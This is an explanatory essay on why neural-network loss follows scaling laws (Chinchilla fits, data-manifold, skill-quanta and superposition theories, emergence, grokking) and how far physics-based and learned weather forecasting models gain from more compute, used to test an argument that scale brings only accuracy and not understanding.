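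Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes a token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the figure Gwern reports.

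The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the original data from a graph and found that the formula fitted it poorly with those constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. Their estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these to Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained to test its findings, and to a hypothetical model with a hundred times the compute, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

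| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/Nᵃ | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| B/Dᵇ | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss, L | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4.4%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. The loss falls so little because most of it is E, which no model can remove, but the part that a better model could remove falls by 56%. The original constants give a somewhat larger fall in total loss, from 1.921 to 1.806.

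*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that splitting extra compute evenly between parameters and data is close to the best use of it, because a and b are nearly equal. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of it on parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the even split by giving Chinchilla the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, so a model's abilities depend at least partly on how its developers spend the compute.

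The formula also implies a limit on scaling compute alone. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and added parameters indefinitely, the data term would stay at 0.0752 and the loss could never fall below 1.892. The model in the right-hand column gets below that with only ten times as many parameters, because it is also trained on ten times as much text.

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. Besiroglu and colleagues also give E a standard error of 0.03, nearly half of the 0.069 by which the loss would still exceed E after the hundredfold increase. So it is hard to know how much room for improvement is left.

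Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* criticizes graphs of scaling laws more generally. Their logarithmic axes turn a power law into a straight line and hide how quickly returns diminish. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so halving it would take about a million times as much compute. The fit doesn't show what kind of thing a network gains from that compute. For that, we need to know why loss follows a power law.

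### A finer grid over the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer an explanation that fits the weather-simulator argument very well. They start by observing that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw form allows. If you set the pixels of a picture at random, you almost always get static. The pictures people take lie on something like a surface within the space of all possible pictures, and the number of independent directions along that surface is its intrinsic dimension, d.

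According to this theory, a network maps its inputs onto such a surface, keeping the features that matter for its task. It then uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. A larger network has smaller regions, just as a more powerful weather simulator has a finer grid.

The exponent follows from geometry. If the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, cut into N smaller cubes with sides of length s, then N = 1/sᵈ. If the network approximates the true function by a flat plane within each small cube, its error there is proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, or 1/N^(4/d). On a two-dimensional surface, four times as many parameters would halve the side of each small cube and reduce the loss sixteenfold. With 50 dimensions, the same reduction would take 2⁵⁰ (about a million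 billion) times as many parameters.

That would explain why the loss falls so slowly and the curve stays smooth over such a long range. It would also mean the surface stays the same while the grid gets finer. Sharma and Kaplan predicted that networks of different sizes would find surfaces of the same dimension, and in the networks they tested, the dimension differed by only about 10%.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce the answers of "teacher" networks, which had random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the students' scaling exponent, as the theory predicted. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to the amount of data. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new case to the nearest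 example shrinks in proportion to 1/D^(1/d), so the network has smaller gaps to fill. Results from teacher and student networks also fitted this prediction, but the researchers describe the relationship as "less clear" for image classifiers on standard datasets.

The grid picture fits language models less well. In the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, loss falls as the number of parameters grows, with an exponent of 0.076. That would correspond to a surface of 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. A generic function on a 90-dimensional surface would give an exponent of about 0.044, so the loss falls faster than the grid picture predicts.

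The theory allows for this, because 4/d is only a minimum. The loss can fall faster if the function has simple structure, such as separate parts that a network can learn independently. Sharma and Kaplan also mention another possible explanation, that mixed-up representations inside the network inflate the measured dimension. If the gap comes from simple structure, it counts against premise 2, because the networks must be using that structure as well as filling in a grid.

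### Skills learned one at a time

A rival explanation is that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta are useful much more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

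Suppose the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Word frequencies follow a similar law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. After the network has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the avoidable loss falls as a power of N. This curve is smooth even though the network gains each skill suddenly.

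Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this can happen. It has 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input contains a subtask label and 100 binary digits, and the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits, different for each subtask, is odd or even. Knowing only one or two of the three digits doesn't help predict the answer, so a network can't partly solve a subtask by learning simpler associations. As the researchers increased the parameters or the data, the network went from failing to solving each subtask at a fairly definite point, roughly from the most common subtask to the least, but the average loss still followed a power law.

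This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, but Michaud and colleagues had built that structure into the data. To see whether language has the same structure, they examined how well models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters predicted each of about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a certain model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once, but admit that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

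They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which the same parameters seemed to matter. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall off with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which fits the theory but would also fit quite a few others.

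Later work has given the theory mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and that the ones they find often don't correspond to recognisable skills. By contrast, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes recent research in which splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden in the average. It also mentions evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. That would make the skills depend on one another, whereas Michaud and colleagues treated them as independent.

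If the theory is even roughly right, premise 2 is too strong. Two networks on the same curve would differ in which procedures they contain, as well as in how accurately they carry them out. A supporter of the weather argument could reply that a network that gains many more narrow skills still has only narrow skills. The theory allows this reply, because a quantum can be a single memorised fact. The theory also offers little support for scaling compute without data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that, on this model, repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills for a network to learn.

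### Overlapping representations and longer contexts

Two more recent explanations make the choice between grids and skills less clear. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start with the limited space inside the network. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It has more than fifty thousand tokens to represent, besides any more abstract concepts, so the directions must overlap and interfere slightly with one another. In their small artificial model, when the overlap was strong, the resulting loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions under a wide range of assumptions about how common each concept was. Four families of real language models fitted the same rule.

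This is more favorable to premise 2, since a wider network would hold much the same concepts with less interference. But the artificial model omits the layers in which a language model does most of its processing. Liu and colleagues associate learning skills and grammar mainly with those layers. Their result explains one source of loss, and a network could gain both cleaner representations and new procedures as it grows.

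*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) went further than earlier theories by predicting the exponent for data from measurements of the text. Its argument uses two facts about language. The correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and the next token becomes easier to predict the more of the preceding text you use. In a small training set, random variation hides the weak correlations between distant tokens. More data makes them detectable, so the network can use text from further back and its loss falls.

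If correlations weaken as distance to the power of −β, and the benefit of extra context shrinks as context length to the power of −γ, the avoidable loss should fall as the amount of data to the power of −γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of training two types of language model on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and found a close match without adjusting anything to fit. The models and datasets were small by current standards.

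This resembles premise 1, since correlations in the data govern how fast the network improves, but the derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that assumption to fail for shallow networks and for programs that count short word sequences, because the number of possible sequences grows far too fast for either to cover. They also cite earlier work on artificial grammars in which correlations between short strings and later tokens were enough to recover the whole hidden hierarchy of rules. On this account, a network can use correlations to find where there is something to learn, and build more than a table of correlations in response.

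There may be no single right explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model in which the grid and skill theories are both special cases. According to a summary of the paper, which case applies depends on whether the data form one dominant surface or many separate clusters of different sizes. Under this model, networks may learn many skills gradually and in parallel even when the clusters are separate. It is still uncertain how well any of these theories applies to large language models. Researchers can't settle the question from the shape of the loss curve, since several different mechanisms would produce the same shape.

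### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers can also measure particular abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gathered examples of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among them. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). They took the idea from physics, where quantitative changes in a system can lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. If scaling causes qualitative changes in networks, premise 2 is wrong.

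Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be artefacts of scoring. Suppose a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. If its accuracy on single digits rises to 80%, its score rises to 33%, and at 95% accuracy it scores 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a graph of the scores would look almost flat and then climb steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that many of the jumps turn into smooth curves when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gives to the correct token.

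*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a response by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level, then began to rise. This turning point remained when they used continuous scores. They therefore proposed to call an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and those with a higher loss do not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* concludes that neither side is right about every case, because whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that researchers still dispute the question. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in very small models too, so such jumps may not require large scale.

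Some of the disagreement is over the word "emergence". According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), researchers use it both for sudden jumps in scores and for any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained to have. Neither meaning quite matches premise 2, which is about whether the network changes in kind. A network could switch gradually from one way of solving a problem to another, which would be a change in kind without a jump. It could also keep the same method and show a jump because of the scoring. Schaeffer's argument removes one piece of evidence against premise 2, but smooth improvement isn't evidence for it.

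### From memorised sums to a procedure

The most direct test is to look inside a network and see whether its method changed. Researchers have done this for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after many more passes over them, learns something that works on new ones. The best-understood case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

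In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with this modulus. It soon answered almost all of these correctly but got almost all the others wrong. At that point it had memorised a table of answers. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after roughly ten thousand passes it could also solve nearly all the sums it had never seen.

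Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network did this. It had learned to represent each number as a set of angles, like positions on several clock faces whose hands turn at different speeds, or frequencies. It combined the angles of the two numbers using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, then chose the answer whose angles matched the result. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in the network's parameters. Performance collapsed when they removed the few frequencies this procedure relied on, but removing the others did no harm.

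The network's scores on new sums jumped suddenly, but the trigonometric procedure had developed gradually. While it was forming, the network still failed on new sums because the memorised answers interfered with the procedure. Scores jumped only after training had removed those answers. The researchers penalised large parameters throughout training, which favoured the procedure because it needed smaller parameters than the memorised table. Without such a penalty, the network kept relying on the table.

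Gwern's case for scale depends on this change from lookup table to algorithm. Between the two stages, the network kept the same number of parameters and made more passes over the same examples. Those passes count as more compute under the 6ND rule, which counts a token every time the network processes it. Longer training here replaced one method of calculation with another, whereas a faster computer does not replace the equations in a physics-based weather model. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about all neural networks.

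It is less certain how much this proves about larger systems. Modular addition has an unusually neat solution, and the network's procedure covers only the 113 numbers in its vocabulary. It could not do the same sums with a modulus of 114 without further training. Language models are also usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a related change in networks that went through their data only once. These networks did badly at first on both training and test examples, slowly developed internal features that didn't immediately improve their results, and then mastered the whole task quite suddenly. So this kind of sudden improvement doesn't require repeated data, although these tasks were also small and had exact solutions.

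### Whether networks favour the right solutions

Even if more compute can make a network change its method, the new method may not be the one we want. Countless functions fit any given set of training examples but differ on other inputs. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of these functions over others. A critic can accept everything about grokking and still say that scale helps only if the network is already biased towards the right kind of solution.

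The essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* collects objections of this sort to the idea that scaled-up language models, with relatively minor changes, will reach human-level intelligence. In the discussion that followed, its author proposed a thought experiment about random forests, a much older learning method that averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. With enough data, a random forest can approximate almost any function, and it keeps improving as the data grow, so there are probably scaling laws for it too. A huge one trained to predict the next word might be very impressive, but few people would expect it to become generally intelligent.

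If that intuition is right, a falling loss can't be enough by itself, because a random forest's loss would fall too. Anyone who expects scale to succeed with neural networks must think they have something a random forest lacks. The essay's author was not convinced that human-level AI is far off, but offered the comparison to show why someone might be.

There are some reasons to think neural networks do more than refine a grid. A decision tree divides its inputs into boxes and gives a fixed answer for each box, which is about as close to the grid picture as a learning method can get. Each layer of a deep network works on the results of the layer before it, which a decision tree has no way to do. This is how the modular-addition network could turn numbers into angles and then combine them. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues also depends on a difference between deep networks and simpler methods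 that have access to the same correlations. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same loss. If size only made the grid finer, it is not obvious why a larger network should learn more from each example.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the loss on text like the training data fell. The gains from scale therefore extended beyond the particular mixture of documents the models had trained on. All the test text was ordinary written English, however, and a model could do well on new documents of that kind and still fail on a problem that needs a method no document contains.

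The choice of architecture still matters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a family of language models that combine two types of layer and can carry out some computations that an ordinary transformer can't. It uses the skill theory to explain why this extra range should also make training more efficient. A network that can express more of the skills in its training text should gain more from each increase in scale. The extra range affects what a network can learn, while inductive bias affects what it tends to learn, but in both cases a design idea changes what the same amount of compute achieves. This favours the main-driver view over the scale-alone claim.

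Defenders of scale also point out that many criticisms of networks would apply to people, such as the criticism that a network relies on rules of thumb and doesn't truly understand. People who easily get around in three dimensions would have great trouble in ten, yet nobody concludes that they have merely memorised some tricks for three-dimensional space. Sceptics answer that a person could learn to work in ten dimensions, slowly and with effort, and that networks may lack this ability to transfer knowledge. The two sides could measure how well networks do this.

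The other reply is that the human brain also seems to learn by adjusting connections between simple units, so some network of that general type must have a suitable inductive bias. This is a fair objection to the view that all neural networks are hopeless. But it is weak evidence about transformers in particular, because the brain's wiring and learning rules may supply biases that transformers lack, and no one has yet found a way to infer a network's inductive bias from its scaling curve.

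## What does a physics-based weather simulator gain from more compute?

The weather-simulator argument uses physics-based weather models as an example of programs that gain only accuracy from more compute. Whether they are a good example depends on how they make forecasts and what they use the extra compute for.

### From observations to a forecast

In the early twentieth century the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed to forecast the weather by solving the equations that govern the air. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (Balaji, 2020) recounts that his methods of solving them were too imprecise, and he turned to drawing maps of air masses instead. Forecasters often searched libraries of old weather maps for one that resembled the present, then looked at what had followed. Computers made the equations usable. The first computer forecast, in March 1950, took about 24 hours to predict 24 hours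 of weather, according to Scaruffi, but before long programs that calculated from physical laws were forecasting better than people who matched patterns in maps.

A modern forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Instruments leave large gaps, so the program takes its previous short forecast as a first guess and corrects it with observations. If the first guess for some place is 10 °C, a thermometer there reads 12 °C, and the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 11 °C. Real systems do this for every place and variable at once. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the procedure at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The program goes over a 12-hour window about a hundred times, adjusting the starting state until the simulated weather matches the observations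 as closely as possible, given the uncertainty of each.

Next, the program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how each cell changes over a short time step. Its equations express the laws of motion for a fluid, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between a gas's pressure, density and temperature. In simplified form, the rule for temperature along one direction is:

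change in temperature = heating − (wind speed × temperature gradient × time step)

Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, and the air gets 0.1 °C colder for each kilometre farther west. In 450 seconds the wind brings in air from 4.5 kilometres away, so a grid cell cools by 0.45 °C unless something heats it. The program updates wind, pressure and moisture in similar ways, then repeats the calculation from the new state. ECMWF's main model in 2015 had two million columns of cells, each 16 kilometres wide, and needed 1,440 ten-minute steps for a ten-day forecast.

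Many important processes are smaller than a grid cell. Clouds reflect sunlight, hills slow the wind, and thunderstorms carry heat upwards, but the grid can't represent individual clouds or hills. Approximate rules called parameterizations estimate the total effect of these processes on a cell from its average temperature, humidity and wind. Some of these rules are based on well-understood physics, while others, as Balaji notes of climate models, are curves that researchers fitted to sparse observations, for instance of ecosystems or of turbulence near the ground.

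Finally, the forecasters repeat the run about 50 times from slightly different starting states, usually with small random changes to the approximate rules as well. This lets them estimate how likely an outcome is and how dependable the forecast is, which a single run can't do, however detailed it is. If it rains in 35 of the 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70%. The closer together the runs stay, the more dependable the forecast is.

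### What finer detail costs

Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of columns. It usually also requires halving the time step, because the calculation becomes inaccurate or unstable if air crosses too many cells in one step. The amount of computation therefore rises eightfold, or sixteenfold if the height of the cells is also halved. ECMWF's cells were 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. If each halving of the width requires eight times the computation, that change alone would have multiplied the computation by about 13,000.

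Actual upgrades can take somewhat less compute than the rule predicts. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a 9-kilometre model with over 900 million grid points on 137 levels, or about 6.6 million columns, and a time step of 450 seconds. It has 3.3 times as many columns as the 16-kilometre model and takes a third more steps, so each level needs about 4.4 times as much computation, compared with 5.6 times under the rule.

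Finer cells also leave less compute for other uses, such as running many forecasts. Some meteorologists at first objected to running 50 forecasts, which takes about 50 times as much compute as running one. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) recalls their argument that most of the compute should go into making a single forecast as good as possible, since the weather a week or so ahead was predictable anyway. The reply was that it is predictable only on average, and that users need to know when a small error is likely to ruin a forecast within days, as occasionally happens.

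### The record of improvement

Forecasters often measure skill by how well they predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, around five kilometres up. They correlate the predicted departures from the normal height with the actual ones, and usually count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60%. By this measure, Zhang and colleagues put the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. Bauer and colleagues describe the trend as a gain of one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew about tenfold every five years over the same period, so each extra day came with roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

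*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error of six-day forecasts reached its lowest value yet in both hemispheres, but that there was no clear recent rise in the number of days for which the correlation stays above 80%, partly because natural variation from year to year hides small gains. An upgrade in November 2024 improved one-day forecasts of winter temperatures near the ground in the northern hemisphere by 11% on a standard score. Faster computers can't explain all of that improvement, because the developers had started using temperature readings from ground stations and improved the rules for land surfaces, among other changes.

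Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much compute improves weather forecasts. They plotted the average error of temperature forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) against the logarithm of the agency's computing power. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop in average error of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The average error of forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, which at that rate corresponds to between eight and nine tenfold increases in compute.

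They made similar comparisons in other fields, including two board games and protein folding prediction. The table's last column shows the results of a stricter check, which compares changes between successive data points instead of long-term trends.

| Field | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation in performance that compute accounts for | Gain in the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 0.21 °F |
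| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 93 points |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 209 points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points |

A gain of 242 rating points means a chess program scores about 80% against its earlier version. Each equal step in performance required multiplying the compute, so returns diminished much as they do in neural networks. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to other causes, such as better algorithms. That remainder is 12% in chess, about half in Go, and between 6% and 27% in weather, depending on how many days ahead the forecast is made.

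These shares probably give compute too much credit. Satellites, observing methods and equations all improved while NOAA's computers got faster, and the calculation doesn't account for them separately. In the stricter check, compute had a statistically significant effect on forecasts three days ahead but not on those for four to seven days, though Thompson and colleagues note that this check would miss any delayed benefit. The protein result is based on five programs. For chess, Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at world-champion level, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with specialised hardware. That is hard to reconcile with a share of only 12% for everything except compute. They also say that compute's share includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

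There is better evidence that compute causes some of the improvement, because forecasters can give the same system more computing time and see whether its forecasts get better. Thompson and colleagues say NOAA runs such tests before buying new machines. It is harder to establish how much of the historical gain came from compute. Bauer and colleagues consider the contributions difficult to separate, because a better model makes better use of observations, and better observations expose faults in the model.

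### Lorenz's limit

The atmosphere itself also limits how much forecasts can improve. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. In that model you can forecast as far ahead as you like if you make the starting error small enough. In 1969 he described a more serious problem, which *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These small errors then spread to larger scales.

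Palmer imagines perfect observations and a model that can forecast seven days ahead. Its only fault is that it treats the air inside each cell as uniform. Halving the cells confines this fault to smaller scales, but errors grow faster there. If they grow twice as fast, the first halving adds half of seven days, the next adds a quarter, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small cells would only double the forecast range. Each halving multiplies the compute by eight, so the fifth would bring the total to about 33,000 times the original and add about five hours. The doubling of the growth rate is an assumption made for illustration. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

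*Revisiting Lorenz’s and Lilly’s Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the usual two-week limit on weather prediction to a model from the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days, though people often credit it to Lorenz's 1969 work. Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with modern models. They ran ECMWF's model from sets of starting states that differed by as much as the uncertainty in current estimates, then from sets that differed by a tenth as much. The first runs differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days, and the second after 14 or 15. Extrapolating from these results, they expected that reducing the starting error further would add perhaps only hours. Smaller features became unpredictable sooner, within three days for anything less than 200 kilometres across.

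Other estimates of the limit exceed two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite simulations in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also used GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, to search for the starting states that would best reproduce the weather of 2020, and the resulting forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. The search used the weather that followed, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The starting states were also partly tailored to GraphCast, since they reduced a second network's error by no more than 21%. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that such networks mostly fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, so a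 long forecast from one of them is weak evidence about the limit in the real atmosphere.

The limit on forecasts comes from the way errors grow, so a meteorologist with a complete understanding of the atmosphere would face it too. The levelling off of forecast accuracy is therefore not evidence that simulators lack understanding.

### When a finer grid replaces an approximate rule

Convection, the rising of warm, moist air, produces showers and thunderstorms. Most of these storms are too narrow for a coarse grid to represent, so the program uses a convection scheme, a rule that estimates how much heat and moisture they carry upwards and how much rain they produce. Programmers can improve this rule without a more powerful computer. ECMWF made fundamental changes to its scheme in 2026, and showers that form over the sea now travel further inland in its forecasts.

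A model with a fine enough grid can do without much of the rule. Zhang and colleagues also used an American model with cells 3 kilometres wide and no convection scheme. Such a model calculates the rise of warm air directly from the equations of motion. As the air cools, its moisture condenses and releases heat, which drives it higher. Approximate rules still handle the cloud droplets, but the model simulates the storm's updraught, path and lifetime, whereas the coarse model only estimated the storm's effects. The fine-grid model needed so much computation that they could run only one pair of ten-day simulations.

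The change is gradual. Bauer and colleagues describe a "grey zone" in which the grid can represent large groups of storms but not the smaller columns of rising air inside them. The program then has to combine direct calculation with an approximate rule without counting the same heat twice. Some columns are too small even for 1-kilometre cells, and in 2015 it was unclear whether cells of that size would remove all the uncertainty about convection. Thompson and colleagues report that a global model with 1-kilometre cells, 200 levels and 100 variables would need about 2,000 times as much computing power as the models of the time.

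More compute can make some qualitative difference even to a weather simulator. With enough of it, the program can represent thunderstorms directly, where before it could only approximate their effects with a rule. People still have to decide when to switch off that rule, but they don't have to write a new law for the storms, because the storms follow from equations already in the program.

### Causal laws in the program

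The equations in a physics-based simulator describe what makes the air move, warm up or release rain. Researchers can therefore use it to find out what would happen if they changed something, as well as what usually happens next. This makes it a poor example of a machine that has only correlations.

Bauer and colleagues give an example from February 2014, when a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. They reran the forecast while keeping the simulated air in that region close to its observed state, and the error over Europe fell by about half. This was an intervention, because they set one part of the simulated atmosphere from outside and measured the effect thousands of kilometres away. Climate researchers similarly raise the amount of carbon dioxide in a model to see how atmospheric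 circulation responds. Parameterizations that are only fitted curves are less trustworthy in such experiments when conditions differ from those of the original observations.

A weather simulator contains causal laws, yet most people would still say it doesn't understand the weather. Their reason can't be that it lacks causal laws, which is a problem for anyone who uses the comparison to show that correlation falls short of understanding. More plausibly, their reason is that the simulator can't explain its forecasts, apply its physics to a new subject, or notice that one of its rules is wrong. A critic would have to show separately that neural networks share these shortcomings.

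The weather simulator works better as an example of a machine that more compute doesn't enable to model new things. However fast the computer, a weather model won't include an ocean, sea ice or ozone chemistry unless someone writes the equations for them. If its rule for sunlight is wrong, a faster computer will apply the wrong rule in finer detail. This is most like running a trained neural network on a faster machine, whereas the claim that scale alone is enough is about using more compute for training.

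## Do neural networks trained on weather records learn the physics?

Neural networks can now forecast the weather about as well as physics-based models, and most of them do it without built-in equations for the atmosphere. They are the most direct test of the weather-simulator argument because deep learning itself does the simulating, and meteorologists already know which physical laws it would have to learn.

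### Forty years of reconstructed weather

A learned weather model needs a complete record of past weather. Most researchers use ERA5, which ECMWF made by combining past observations with short physics-based forecasts, much as it does to find the starting state for a new forecast. ERA5 describes the whole atmosphere hour by hour. One typical selection from it has 71 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at each of 721 × 1,440 points on the globe, or about 74 million numbers for every hour.

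During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later, often six. The loss is usually the average squared difference between the prediction and the record. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps of six hours.

The network gets some of its physics from the physics-based model that filled the gaps between observations in ERA5, so the training data already follow the known laws fairly closely. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, mention the first learned models that work directly from observations, but most learned models still start from a state that a physics-based system has prepared.

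Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) say in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that the networks, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics-based models. A single graphics chip can produce a forecast in minutes.

These networks are also accurate. Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN), on land temperatures in 2022. Both produce many possible forecasts, as ECMWF's 50-run system does. By a standard score for such forecasts, WeatherNext 2's error three days ahead was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's system, and WeatherGen's was 17% lower. The practical advantage is smaller, because many weather services correct their forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a simple correction of this kind reduced ECMWF's error by 14%.

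*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models that give a single forecast, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model, HRES, was marginally better than three learned models at one day ahead. Further ahead, Microsoft's Aurora gave the best temperature forecasts.

Weather services have adopted the method quickly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite two learned models, FastNet and ECMWF's AIFS, as examples of what leading centres are bringing into operation. According to FERS's *Data driven climate modelling*, ECMWF set up a team of 50 people to develop AIFS, and NOAA has released its own suite of AI forecasting models.

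### Where extra compute stops helping

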